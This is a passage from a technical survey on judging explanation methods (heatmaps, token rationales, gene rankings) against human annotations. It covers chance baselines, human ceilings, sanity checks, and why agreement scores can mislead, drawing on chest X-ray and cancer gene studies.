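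*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) follows the revised recommendation to average over IoU cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and to consider every patch, not just the largest.

### Scoring words and ranked genes

For text, the usual score is token F1. If P is the share of the chosen words that annotators marked and R the share of the marked words that the explanation chose,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

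In the invented film review with four pieces of evidence, the only word selected by attribution A is "delightful". Against the complete rationale, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40, while attribution B's F1 is 0.86. For a single text, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures rank explanations in the same order. F1 doesn't take into account the scores of the selected words, and it depends on how many words the evaluator allows in the selection.

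The chance value depends on how much of the text the annotators marked. Selecting the same number of words at random gives an expected F1 equal to the share of the text they marked. This share is about 0.09 for the original movie rationales and 0.19 for the complete ones that DeYoung and colleagues collected. An F1 of 0.30 would be about three times chance against the original rationales but only 1.6 times against the complete ones.

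For genes, evaluators usually look at the top k of the ranking:

precision at k = listed genes in the top k / k

recall at k = listed genes in the top k / listed genes in total.

Suppose a model uses 20,000 genes, 100 of which are on a curated list, and an explanation's top 50 genes include five of those 100. Precision is 5/50 = 0.10 and recall is 5/100 = 0.05. Both are low, but five listed genes is 20 times the average for a random top 50, which is 50 × 100 / 20,000 = 0.25. Recall also couldn't have exceeded 0.50, because only 50 places were available for 100 genes.

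The hypergeometric enrichment test gives the probability of doing at least this well by luck. With N genes in total, K of them listed, the probability of x or more hits in a random top k is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ_{i=x}^{min(k,K)} C(K, i) C(N − K, k − i) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the example, this is about 5 in a million. The agreement is far above chance, yet 45 of the 50 genes are not on the list. The test says nothing about those 45, which could be new signals, shortcuts or noise.

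Suppose the analyst had filtered the genes before training, leaving the model only 200, including the same 100. Chance alone would then give 50 × 100 / 200 = 25 hits. A precision of 0.50, five times the earlier value, would be no better than chance, and the p-value would fall below 0.05 only at 31 hits or more. If the evaluator forgot about the filter and kept N at 20,000, 25 hits would have a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰. N therefore has to be the number of genes the model could use, not the number in the genome.

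For the breast-cancer subtypes, at least three of the top ten genes in the ranking by Agarwal and colleagues belonged to PAM50. At most 50 of the model's 5,000 inputs were PAM50 genes, so ten genes picked at random would include no more than 0.1 of them on average. The p-value for finding three or more is about 1 in 10,000.

The test assumes that every set of k genes is equally likely. But the expression levels of real genes rise and fall together, so five listed genes may all reach the top because the model picked up one shared pattern, and the true p-value is then larger. A more realistic baseline would come from repeatedly shuffling the patients' labels, retraining the model and counting the hits. This is much slower, but it preserves the relationships between the genes.

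Precision at k and the enrichment test do not depend on where in the top k the hits are. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which Ciaperoni and colleagues used for drug targets, gives more weight to hits nearer the top. In the example, the NDCG is 0.23 if the five hits come first and 0.07 if they are in positions 46 to 50. The NDCG expected by chance is 0.005 with 20,000 genes and 0.50 with 200. NDCG does not measure how large the attributions are, and its weights are a convention with no biological basis.

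### Chance and the human ceiling for images

A randomly placed point would hit a region covering 8% of the image 8% of the time. That baseline is usually too easy to beat, because photographers put the subject in the middle and organs have fixed places in the body.

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, pointing at the centre of the photograph had a hit rate of 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, higher than the 68.1% that one attribution method scored on one of the networks. The centre's hit rate fell to 42.6% on the harder PASCAL photographs, where the target covered less than a quarter of the image and shared it with another kind of object. On COCO, which has smaller objects and more of them per photograph, it was 27.7%. A hit rate of 60% would therefore be worse than pointing at the centre on the full PASCAL set, but much better on COCO.

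As their baseline, Choe and colleagues used a blurred spot in the centre of each image, which requires no model. It got 52.5% of the boxes right on ImageNet, compared with 63.5% for CAM. On the bird photographs, 66% of the models they trained with randomly chosen settings did worse than the spot.

At the other end of the scale is the human ceiling. Evaluators can place a score between the two with

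(score − chance) / (ceiling − chance).

On the chest X-rays that Gosai and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 55% of the way from chance to the radiologists' score, while the older network with Grad-CAM scored 70% of the way.

The ceiling varies a lot with the target. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, radiologists who drew boxes around the heart and lungs had an average IoU of about 0.92 with each other, compared with 0.72 for outlines of an enlarged heart in CheXlocalize. A heatmap with an IoU of 0.70 would be close to the ceiling in CheXlocalize but well below it in REFLACX.

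### Qiu's displaced boxes

A centred spot is still not quite a fair comparison, because its box may be larger or smaller than the heatmap's. Qiu's study, a single-author preprint, keeps the heatmap's box and changes only its position. For each finding in ChestX-ray14, Qiu tried a shifted position, a random one and the centre of the film, and used the most successful of the three as the baseline for the heatmap's original box. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1, a very lenient threshold.

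Besides CAM and Grad-CAM, Qiu tested a new method called PACE. It multiplies the CAM heatmap by a second map, which shows where the film looks unusual compared with 1,000 other films. The second map comes from a separate network that never saw a disease label. The results for DenseNet-121 were

| | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical box area, relative to the radiologist's | 5.92 | 2.80 | 1.40 |
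| Share of boxes correct, averaged over eight findings | 0.484 | 0.533 | 0.598 |
| Same share for the best displaced boxes | 0.371 | 0.363 | 0.325 |
| Findings on which the method beat them | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Correlation with a removal test | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.154 |

Displaced boxes thus achieved about three-quarters of CAM's score. The counts are out of seven because Qiu left out cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. On a looser measure, which requires only a tenth of the predicted box to lie inside the radiologist's, a box in a fixed position was correct on every film with cardiomegaly. The heart is large and always in about the same place, so a correct box for cardiomegaly can't show whether a heatmap has located anything. Without cardiomegaly, CAM's average on that measure falls from 0.490 to 0.417.

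CAM and Grad-CAM beat the displaced boxes on two to four of the seven findings, depending on the network and the measure. On CheXlocalize, they did so on only two or three of the eight to ten findings that Qiu could test.

Qiu also checked whether the test might be too hard by applying it to the second group of radiologists in CheXlocalize, with the first group's outlines as the reference. The radiologists' boxes beat displaced copies on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on the measure, the box rule and which group served as the reference. The test can therefore clearly be passed, although this comparison somewhat favours the radiologists because it includes only findings that both groups had marked.

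A heatmap can fail this test and still contain information about position, because each finding has at most 180 boxes and picking the best of three placements after the fact makes the test stricter than it looks. A heatmap with a low score can also contain such information. Grad-CAM located only 13% of nodules on the looser measure, but it was right in all of the seven to ten cases where it and the displaced box disagreed.

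Box size also affects IoU. A box with 5.92 times the area of the radiologist's can't have an IoU above 0.17, even if it is well centred. When Qiu raised CAM's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, its typical box shrank to 1.45 times the radiologist's. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 0.527 to 0.586, but the share with at least 0.5 fell from 0.141 to 0.059. With PACE's and CAM's boxes about the same size, PACE's lead at the IoU cut-off of 0.1 fell from 0.108 to 0.050. On CheXlocalize, PACE was 0.056 behind CAM at the standard threshold and 0.013 ahead at matched sizes, though that lead wasn't significant.

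Changing the rule for drawing the box changed CAM's score by only about 0.02 and Grad-CAM's by about 0.01. But PACE's heatmaps break up into separate patches, as in the invented example, and its score fell from 0.636 to 0.420, below both older methods, when Qiu used the patch containing the peak instead of the largest patch.

PACE had the best overlap at the lenient cut-off but was the least faithful to the classifier. To measure faithfulness (last row of the table), Qiu covered each cell of a 16 by 16 grid in turn, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and correlated these changes with the heatmap. PACE came last on all three networks and also on CheXlocalize, because half of it comes from a network that has nothing to do with the classifier's prediction. On its own, that half got 0.504 of the boxes right, compared with 0.484 for CAM. A map with no information about the classifier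 can therefore agree with radiologists about as well as a standard explanation does. Choosing a method by overlap alone would favour PACE, although CAM better reflects why the classifier made its prediction.

None of the three correlations is high, and a second removal test didn't rank the methods consistently across networks. Qiu developed PACE on the same 984 boxes used to score it, so its measured lead may be overstated. This doesn't affect the results for CAM and Grad-CAM, which are much older. Nobody else has repeated the displaced-box test on these datasets.

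### A procedure for reporting agreement

1. Fix the score, the threshold and the box rule before looking at the results. If the threshold needs tuning, do it on separate annotated cases. Choe and colleagues set aside about 5 to 25 images per class for this, and they count repeated checks of the test results as a breach of the protocol. ChestX-ray14 has no separate annotated set, so anyone who tunes a method on its boxes should say so.

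2. State which cases count. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident, so a filter for confident predictions will tend to raise the score.

3. Report a chance baseline with the same advantages as the explanation. For a box, that means the same box in another position. For a gene ranking, it means the same number of genes drawn from the model's actual inputs.

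4. Report the human ceiling on the same cases, with the same score and the same averaging. *MedicalPatchNet* does this by listing the radiologists' hit rates alongside those of the heatmaps.

5. Give intervals by case. In CheXlocalize, Qiu had 2,744 boxes on 584 films, and boxes on the same film tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Instead, draw 584 films at random with replacement, keep all the boxes on each, recompute the score, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. For a global gene ranking the cases are the patients, so each repetition has to retrain the model and rank the genes again.

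## Judging what high agreement shows

An explanation can score well above a fair chance baseline and still reveal little about the model. Some methods find the obvious object in a picture regardless of what the classifier does, and others agree with people because someone tuned them to do so.

### Agreement that doesn't depend on the model

*Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) describes a heatmap that always highlights the centre of the face. It would look convincing on almost any portrait, but anyone could produce it without running the face-recognition model. Edge detectors also need no trained model, since they only mark sharp changes in brightness. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that edge detectors produce output strikingly like that of some attribution methods. In a photograph of a bird against the sky, most of the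 edges belong to the bird, so an edge detector would also agree quite well with an outline of the bird.

Tuning can have a similar effect, because a developer may try many versions of a method and keep the one that best overlaps with doctors' outlines. Qiu's PACE heatmaps, for example, overlapped well with radiologists' boxes although half of each map came from a network unrelated to the diagnosis. A developer can also directly optimise explanations to look acceptable. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which such explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

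### The randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check. If a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, then destroying what it has learned should change the heatmap. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue down the network, one layer or block at a time, until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 rounds.
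4. After each round, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original, for example by correlating the ranks of the pixels.

If the heatmap hardly changes when the model's weights are randomised, nobody can use it to find a fault in the model. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while keeping the others intact, and got similar results.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps can't reflect any real relationship between images and labels.

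Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Guided backpropagation failed. It's a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

After the researchers randomised several blocks, the bird in one test image was still visible in the integrated gradients map, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high for absolute values and fell to about zero when signs were included.

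This happens because the method multiplies a gradient by the input. Suppose an image has four pixels, x = (0, 0, 1, 1), and the last two form a white digit on a black background. With invented gradients, the products are

trained network: (0.5, −0.2, 0.8, 0.3) × x = (0, 0, 0.8, 0.3)

random network: (−0.3, 0.9, −0.6, 0.4) × x = (0, 0, −0.6, 0.4).

The trained network's explanation and the random network's both put their highest score on the digit, so both get a perfect hit against an outline of the digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map regardless of the weights. They also ran the sanity checks on text and found that the conclusions about images don't transfer directly.

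An evaluator with a reference set can also score the randomised network's heatmaps against the same outlines. If the hit rate barely falls, the original agreement depended little on what the network learned.

### Disputes about the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods failed sanity checks because of the images used. If a picture contains only a digit, a random network may well respond most to the digit, as a trained one does. The two heatmaps should then look alike even if the method works perfectly.

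To remove this problem, Yona and Greenfeld put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one of two groups. In this example, the correct label was "espresso". Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. The method therefore depends on the model, at least on this task. Yona and Greenfeld show this with example images, not similarity scores, but the examples are clear enough to count against rejecting the method outright.

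Their argument makes single-object photographs look worse as a reference, though. If even a random network's heatmap should land on the object, we learn very little about the trained network when its heatmap lands there too. Pictures with a second, irrelevant object make a much better test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One common similarity measure, SSIM, includes the factor

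(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between the two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the method appears extremely sensitive to the model. A noisy method can therefore beat a more informative one.

Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the part that keeps its learned weights and g is the part with random ones. If φ ignores a patch of grass, the whole network ignores it whatever g does, so a faithful heatmap should give the grass a score of zero before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that bypass the randomised layer, so even their output changes little. In these cases, a faithful explanation should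 stay similar.

Binder and colleagues also compared methods on 1,000 photographs with a removal test that replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although it does worse than both under randomisation. The removal test is imperfect, since blurred patches are unnatural too. But the disagreement between the two tests supports their recommendation to treat randomisation as pass or fail, rather than prefer one passing method over another because its heatmaps changed more.

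Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test with two new versions. One averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the heatmap comparison with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes once all the weights are random. They report that both are more reliable than the original.

A method can also be modified to pass a test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for two existing methods by making the possible labels compete for each pixel. The change may also have improved the maps, but passing shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, not that it correctly describes how the model uses them.

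### Plausible heatmaps and correct diagnoses

Chapagai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sensible-looking heatmap indicates that the diagnosis is right. They trained two models on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). One was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and the other was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes the image as a grid of patches. They then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi.

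Each pair of an X-ray and a possible finding counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. The models flagged a finding when its score exceeded a threshold tuned on NIH data. Depending on the model and site, 47% to 66% of these flags were wrong, so a reliable warning sign would have been very useful.

The heatmaps passed the randomisation test. Randomising only the final layer reduced the correlation with the original Grad-CAM maps to 0.030 for DenseNet and −0.125 for the transformer. But the maps often missed what radiologists had marked, even for the better model (0.575 against the radiologists' 0.888 on the Stanford films). Over all the annotated findings, DenseNet's hit rate was 0.487 at the NIH, 0.541 at Stanford and 0.327 in Hanoi. For individual findings, it ranged from 0.964 for an enlarged heart at the NIH to 0.053 for pleural thickening in Hanoi.

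Chapagai and colleagues measured plausibility by computing enrichment, the measure from the previous section, for a region around the lungs and heart that a program had outlined, rather than for the radiologists' marks. This region is a much weaker reference than a lesion outline, because a heatmap on the wrong lung can score as well as one on the tumour.

This choice makes sense because a hospital using the model has no lesion outlines for new patients but can locate the chest automatically. Also, if a model reports a tumour that doesn't exist, a radiologist has nothing to outline. But the results apply only to concentration in the chest, and a more specific measure of plausibility might do better.

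The researchers specified beforehand that they would test whether enrichment separates correct flags from wrong ones, and whether it improves an error detector based on the model's confidence. That detector combined how far a score exceeded the threshold with how much the prediction changed when the film was mirrored. They fitted it on half of the NIH test patients and used it unchanged on the other half and at the other sites. In the table, an AUC of enrichment above 0.5 means correct flags tend to have higher enrichment than wrong ones.

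| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet: AUC of enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Transformer: AUC of enrichment alone | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| DenseNet: change in the detector's AUC from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer: change in the detector's AUC from adding enrichment | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to chance almost everywhere. Distance from the threshold did better, but its AUCs of about 0.61 to 0.69 were still modest. The often-quoted maximum gain of 0.011 is an upper limit from the confidence intervals; the largest measured gain for flags was about 0.005.

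Hanoi is the exception, because DenseNet's more concentrated heatmaps tended to accompany correct flags there. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated heatmaps had been wrong slightly more often than other flags at the same confidence. The detector had therefore learned to treat concentration as a sign of a wrong flag, which made it worse in Hanoi. LIME and SHAP also showed a more favourable relationship in Hanoi than at the NIH, so a quirk of Grad-CAM is unlikely to explain the difference.

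The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. Suppose heatmaps for an enlarged heart are very concentrated at both sites, and these flags are mostly right in Hanoi but mostly wrong at the NIH. Concentration would then be associated with correct flags in Hanoi and wrong flags at the NIH, even if it couldn't separate right from wrong among the enlarged-heart flags. Within single findings, DenseNet's typical AUC was indeed only 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Label errors may also have contributed, since some "wrong" flags at the NIH were probably real findings missing from the written reports.

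Refitting the detector with local labels removed the harm but didn't produce a clear gain for flags. It helped somewhat with findings the models had missed, where a concentrated heatmap often meant that the evidence had fallen just short of the threshold. Adding enrichment raised the AUC for detecting missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to get this benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think those cases would be better used to adjust the thresholds.

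It's less surprising that heatmaps add so little once we look at how DenseNet produces its score. For a class c, its class activation map M_c satisfies

Σ M_c(u, v) = HW × (z_c − b_c),

where the sum runs over the H × W cells of the map, z_c is the class score and b_c is a constant. Grad-CAM keeps the positive part of this map. The heatmap therefore shows where the evidence behind the score came from, and doesn't provide a second opinion on the diagnosis. A confident false alarm also needs strong evidence, and that evidence usually lies in the chest too.

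The study is a preprint that covers two models and uses one measure of plausibility. But Chapagai and colleagues cite a study by Zain and colleagues that used the boxes radiologists drew on the Hanoi films and also concluded that overlap isn't evidence of a correct diagnosis.

### Heatmaps and people's decisions

Even if heatmaps don't flag errors automatically, they might help people find them. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Most participants also saw some kind of explanation. Two-thirds of the selected photographs had a wrong label, and the researchers had subtly altered half of these to fool the classifier.

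| Explanation shown | Correct answers, everyday objects and animals | Correct answers, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small part of an image that best supports the label. The salient-object map comes from a separate network that highlights the main object without using the classifier. On everyday images, people's performance didn't differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap, even though the salient-object map contains no information about the classifier.

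Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people did better on images where the heatmap matched a hand-drawn box more closely. For Grad-CAM on everyday images, the correlation was 0.22 for overlap and 0.21 for hit rate. For the dog breeds and for extremal perturbation, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These correlations probably understate the relationship somewhat, because few people saw each combination of image and heatmap, so the accuracy for a single image is noisy. They also cover only correctly labelled images, since the boxes mark the true object. They therefore show whether a well-placed heatmap helps people accept a correct label, but not whether it helps them reject a wrong one, which matters more for safety.

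The study is five years old, and its participants were mostly laypeople. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) later ran a randomised study with clinicians. According to Chapagai and colleagues, it found that explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. For text, Nguyen and colleagues cite several studies in which highlighted words improved people's accuracy. But in one, the explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right.

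### Whether plausibility should be a criterion

Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop the common practice of using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanations. They cite a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

Jacovi and Goldberg objected that plausible explanations may be unfaithful. Jin and colleagues describe a further problem that arises even if the explanations are reasonably faithful. One prediction can have several reasonably faithful explanations, and a developer who chooses the most plausible one will do so for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction "misleading" because it gives the user a reason to trust a mistake.

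Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a doctor accepts its answer whenever the explanation looks sensible. If the explanation always looks sensible, the doctor will also be right 80% of the time and adds nothing. The doctor's review can improve accuracy only if explanations tend to look worse when the model is wrong. This was far from true in Chapagai and colleagues' data, where fewer than 3% of DenseNet's flags had heatmaps less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be, although about half or more of the flags were wrong.

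Jin and colleagues also reject the idea that people need plausible explanations to understand a model. An implausible explanation can still be easy to understand, as when a heatmap shows that a pneumonia classifier relied on a metal marker.

This is a strong case against using plausibility as a general measure of quality, but it's weaker for the heatmaps Covert and Lee mention that direct a doctor's attention, because agreement with a lesion outline measures fairly directly how well they do that. Such heatmaps should also be compared with a program trained specifically to locate lesions, which may do the job better. A test with radiologists would still be needed to show that the heatmaps help them miss fewer lesions or work faster, since Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that good localisation doesn't guarantee better decisions.

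Plausibility is also relevant when a hospital wants to check that a model follows accepted practice. Jin and colleagues accept a similar use of plausibility, as an intermediate step towards detecting bias or verifying decisions, provided that someone shows that it tracks the bias or the quality of the decisions.

For such a check, poor agreement is usually more informative than good agreement. If a faithful method repeatedly highlights areas outside the chest, the hospital has good reason to investigate before using the model. If it highlights areas inside the chest, the hospital can worry less about markers in the corners, but the model might still be relying on chest drains. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so they would not help the model find untreated cases.

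## Finding the cause of low agreement

A low agreement score can have four causes: the explanation is wrong about the model, the model uses a shortcut, the model uses legitimate evidence outside the reference set, or the reference set is wrong or incomplete. Legitimate evidence may be missing on purpose, since a minimal rationale includes only some of it. The score alone doesn't show which cause applies, so the evaluator needs further checks.

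### Deleting features from the input

The easiest checks use the model as it is. Call the reference features R and the features with the highest attributions H. When agreement is low, R and H barely overlap, so the evaluator can record the model's score after each of four deletions: R alone, H alone, both, and everything except R.

Suppose a heatmap highlights the metal marker on a pneumonia film, while the radiologist has outlined the opacity. Either of the two classifiers from the earlier example could lie behind this heatmap, and so could a third, which gives a high score if the film contains either the opacity or the marker. With invented numbers, the checks give

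| Film | Relies on the opacity | Relies on the marker | Responds to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole film | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Opacity painted over | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Marker painted over | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Both painted over | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Everything except the opacity painted over | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the classifier relies on the opacity, painting over the marker changes nothing, and the heatmap is wrong. If it relies on the marker, the heatmap is right, as in the earlier example. If it responds to either, painting over one area at a time changes nothing, so an evaluator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither area matters. If the score stays high even with both painted over, the classifier is using something that neither the radiologist nor the heatmap highlighted.

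Any large hole in an image can lower the score, so the evaluator should also delete equally large areas at random and compare the drops. Repeating the test with a different filling is also worthwhile, since *ICE* found that the choice of replacement text could reverse the verdict on an explanation. If the result depends on the filling, it isn't evidence for any of the four causes.

### Training on the reference features alone

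Deleting features shows which ones the trained model depends on, but not how much evidence the reference features contain. The evaluator can measure that by training a new model on R alone and comparing its accuracy on new cases with the full model's.

If the new model does as well, R contains enough evidence for the task, and any other evidence that the original model used was a substitute for R. If the new model does much worse, the rest of the input contains something useful that R lacks. That could be legitimate evidence or a shortcut, since a shortcut also raises accuracy on data from the same source. Zaidan and colleagues found such a drop in performance with the movie reviews, probably in part because the annotator didn't have to mark all the evidence.

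This check works best for genes, because the same list applies to every patient. It can go badly wrong for images, because a radiologist outlines an opacity only on films that show one. A model trained on the outlined areas could learn that any outlined area means pneumonia, without learning what pneumonia looks like. To prevent this, the evaluator would need similar outlines on healthy films, drawn by someone who doesn't know the diagnosis.

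### Asking annotators again

Annotators can settle some disputes by reviewing highlighted features that they or their colleagues left out. The evaluator can mix these features with others that scored near zero and ask whether each one is good evidence for the label, as in a blind literature search for genes.

Suppose annotators accept 30 of 40 highlighted words and 6 of 40 low-scoring ones. The reference set is then clearly incomplete, and the explanation should have scored higher. If they accept about 6 of 40 in both groups, the reference set is probably not the problem. But annotators can't recognise a signal that nobody knows about yet, so their rejection doesn't prove that the model is using a shortcut.

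Sometimes the reference is wrong for the whole dataset. MUTAG is a collection of molecules, some of which cause genetic mutations. Several evaluations took a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms (NO₂) as the correct explanation. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) found in *DT+GNN* that every molecule in MUTAG contains this group, so its presence can't distinguish the molecules that cause mutations from those that don't. They think the error may have arisen because several studies used another dataset, Mutagenicity, but called it MUTAG. A simple rule that counts how many bonds the atoms have gets 89% accuracy on MUTAG, but an explanation that correctly described this rule would have scored badly against the NO₂ reference. Before blaming an explanation or a model, an evaluator should first do the simpler check of whether the reference feature differs between the labels.

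### Redundant features

Suppose two features x1 and x2 always have the same value. Then the model

f(x) = a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2

makes the same predictions for every value of a. The data can't determine a, so it depends on how someone trained the model. Ridge regression penalises a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 1/2, so it divides the weight equally. The lasso penalises |a| + |1 − a|, which equals 1 for every a between 0 and 1, so it has no preference and may put all the weight on one feature.

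If the reference set names only x1, and each model randomly picks either x1 or an interchangeable feature, half of the models fail the comparison even though they make the same predictions as the other half. With ten such pairs, and one feature from each pair in the reference set, a model matches five of the ten on average, and one model in 1,024 matches all ten.

The evaluator can avoid this by grouping features that carry the same information and counting a hit if the explanation picks any feature in the group. But two features may carry the same information only in the collected data. For example, the opacity and the marker would be redundant at a hospital where every pneumonia film had both, but not elsewhere.

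### Equally accurate gene panels

Redundancy is normal in gene data. Liat Ein-Dor and colleagues showed this in 2005 in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer: is it unique?* Several studies had published gene sets that predicted survival, but the sets had almost no genes in common. To test whether differences in patients and laboratories explained this, Ein-Dor and colleagues used a single dataset and the method that had produced a well-known set of 70 genes, and varied only which patients they used to select the genes. The selected genes changed strongly, and many of the resulting lists would have been equally predictive. Many genes were correlated with survival to a similar degree, so small fluctuations between groups of patients could change their ranking.

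*Most random gene expression signatures are significantly associated with breast cancer outcome* (Venet et al., 2011) compared 47 published gene signatures for breast cancer with random sets of the same size. Of the 47, 28 did not predict the outcome significantly better than random genes. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with the outcome, largely because so many genes vary with how fast the tumour's cells divide. A list compiled from such signatures would be a poor reference, since a model could predict just as well without using any of its genes.

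*Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models* (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2023) reports deletion tests on a logistic regression that distinguished 33 types of cancer using 16,335 genes, with a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. The researchers ranked the genes by integrated gradients for each tumour. Keeping only about 49 top genes left the prediction unchanged, so those genes were sufficient. But they weren't necessary, because the prediction suffered only after about 817 top genes were removed. (Both counts are approximate because they were converted from an average score.) Any 800 genes picked at random were also enough for good performance, even if the researchers first excluded the most important ones. This model is like the classifier that responds to either area, but with thousands of genes instead of two areas.

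They also simulated data in which known groups of genes defined each class. In the harder simulation, the logistic regression was 99.9% accurate, yet only 43% of its top genes belonged to the defining groups. When they spread each gene's score over the genes correlated with it, agreement rose to 96%. So an accurate model and a correct reference set can still produce low agreement if the comparison treats each gene separately. Spreading the scores may work less well on real tumours, because the simulation was designed so that correlated genes mostly belonged to the same group.

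*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) shows that the strength of regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model's weights small, can change which genes rank as most important, though few people would think of it as affecting the explanation. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using 1,000 genes from TCGA. Each model used one of 100 splits of the patients into training and test groups and one of 100 regularisation strengths. Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points. However, the average importance profiles for the two ends of the range shared only about 34 of their top 50 genes.

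Some genes reached the top 50 almost exclusively under either strong or weak regularisation. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of the 100 splits, and for weakly regularised models in none. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87. A reference list with HMGCS2 but not CCK would therefore favour strong regularisation. SHAP gives the same scores every time for a given logistic regression, and the patients were the same within each split, so the attribution method did not cause these differences.

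Equal accuracy doesn't make the two sets of genes equally useful for biology, though. Bensmail compared tumour and normal tissue at each of the 30 sites that had contributed enough of it, using the 12 genes most characteristic of each end of the regularisation range. Ten of the strong-regularisation genes differed in the same direction at most sites, compared with five of the weak-regularisation genes. The explanations covered only 200 borderline patients per split, so clear-cut cases might show less disagreement.

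Researchers often average the explanations of many models, hoping to get a more reliable list. In Bensmail's simulations, the averaged top 50 shared a mean of 41 genes with one of the fitted models, but which model depended on the range of regularisation strengths the simulated researcher had searched. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 lists from a conventional range of strengths. Bensmail also reconstructed a published biomarker study and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The closest refit contained 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene in that list was in the top 50 of every refit.

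An evaluator who gets a low score should therefore retrain the model several times with different settings and patient samples, and score each version. If versions with the same accuracy score anywhere from 10% to 60%, the original model's score of 20% is little evidence about the attribution method.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can also help a model without predicting anything by itself. Let z be a signal and d a disturbance, independent of each other and with an average of zero. The outcome is y and the model sees x1 and x2:

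y = z, x1 = z + d, x2 = d.

The expected squared error of a linear model with weights w1 and w2 is

E[(y − w1x1 − w2x2)²] = (1 − w1)² Var(z) + (w1 + w2)² Var(d).

Both terms are zero only if w1 = 1 and w2 = −1. The best linear model is therefore x1 − x2, which equals z and makes no errors. Yet x2 is uncorrelated with y, because Cov(x2, y) = Cov(d, z) = 0, so a model given only x2 could do no better than predict the average. A model given only x1 couldn't remove the disturbance. If z and d have equal variance, its lowest possible error is half the variance of y.

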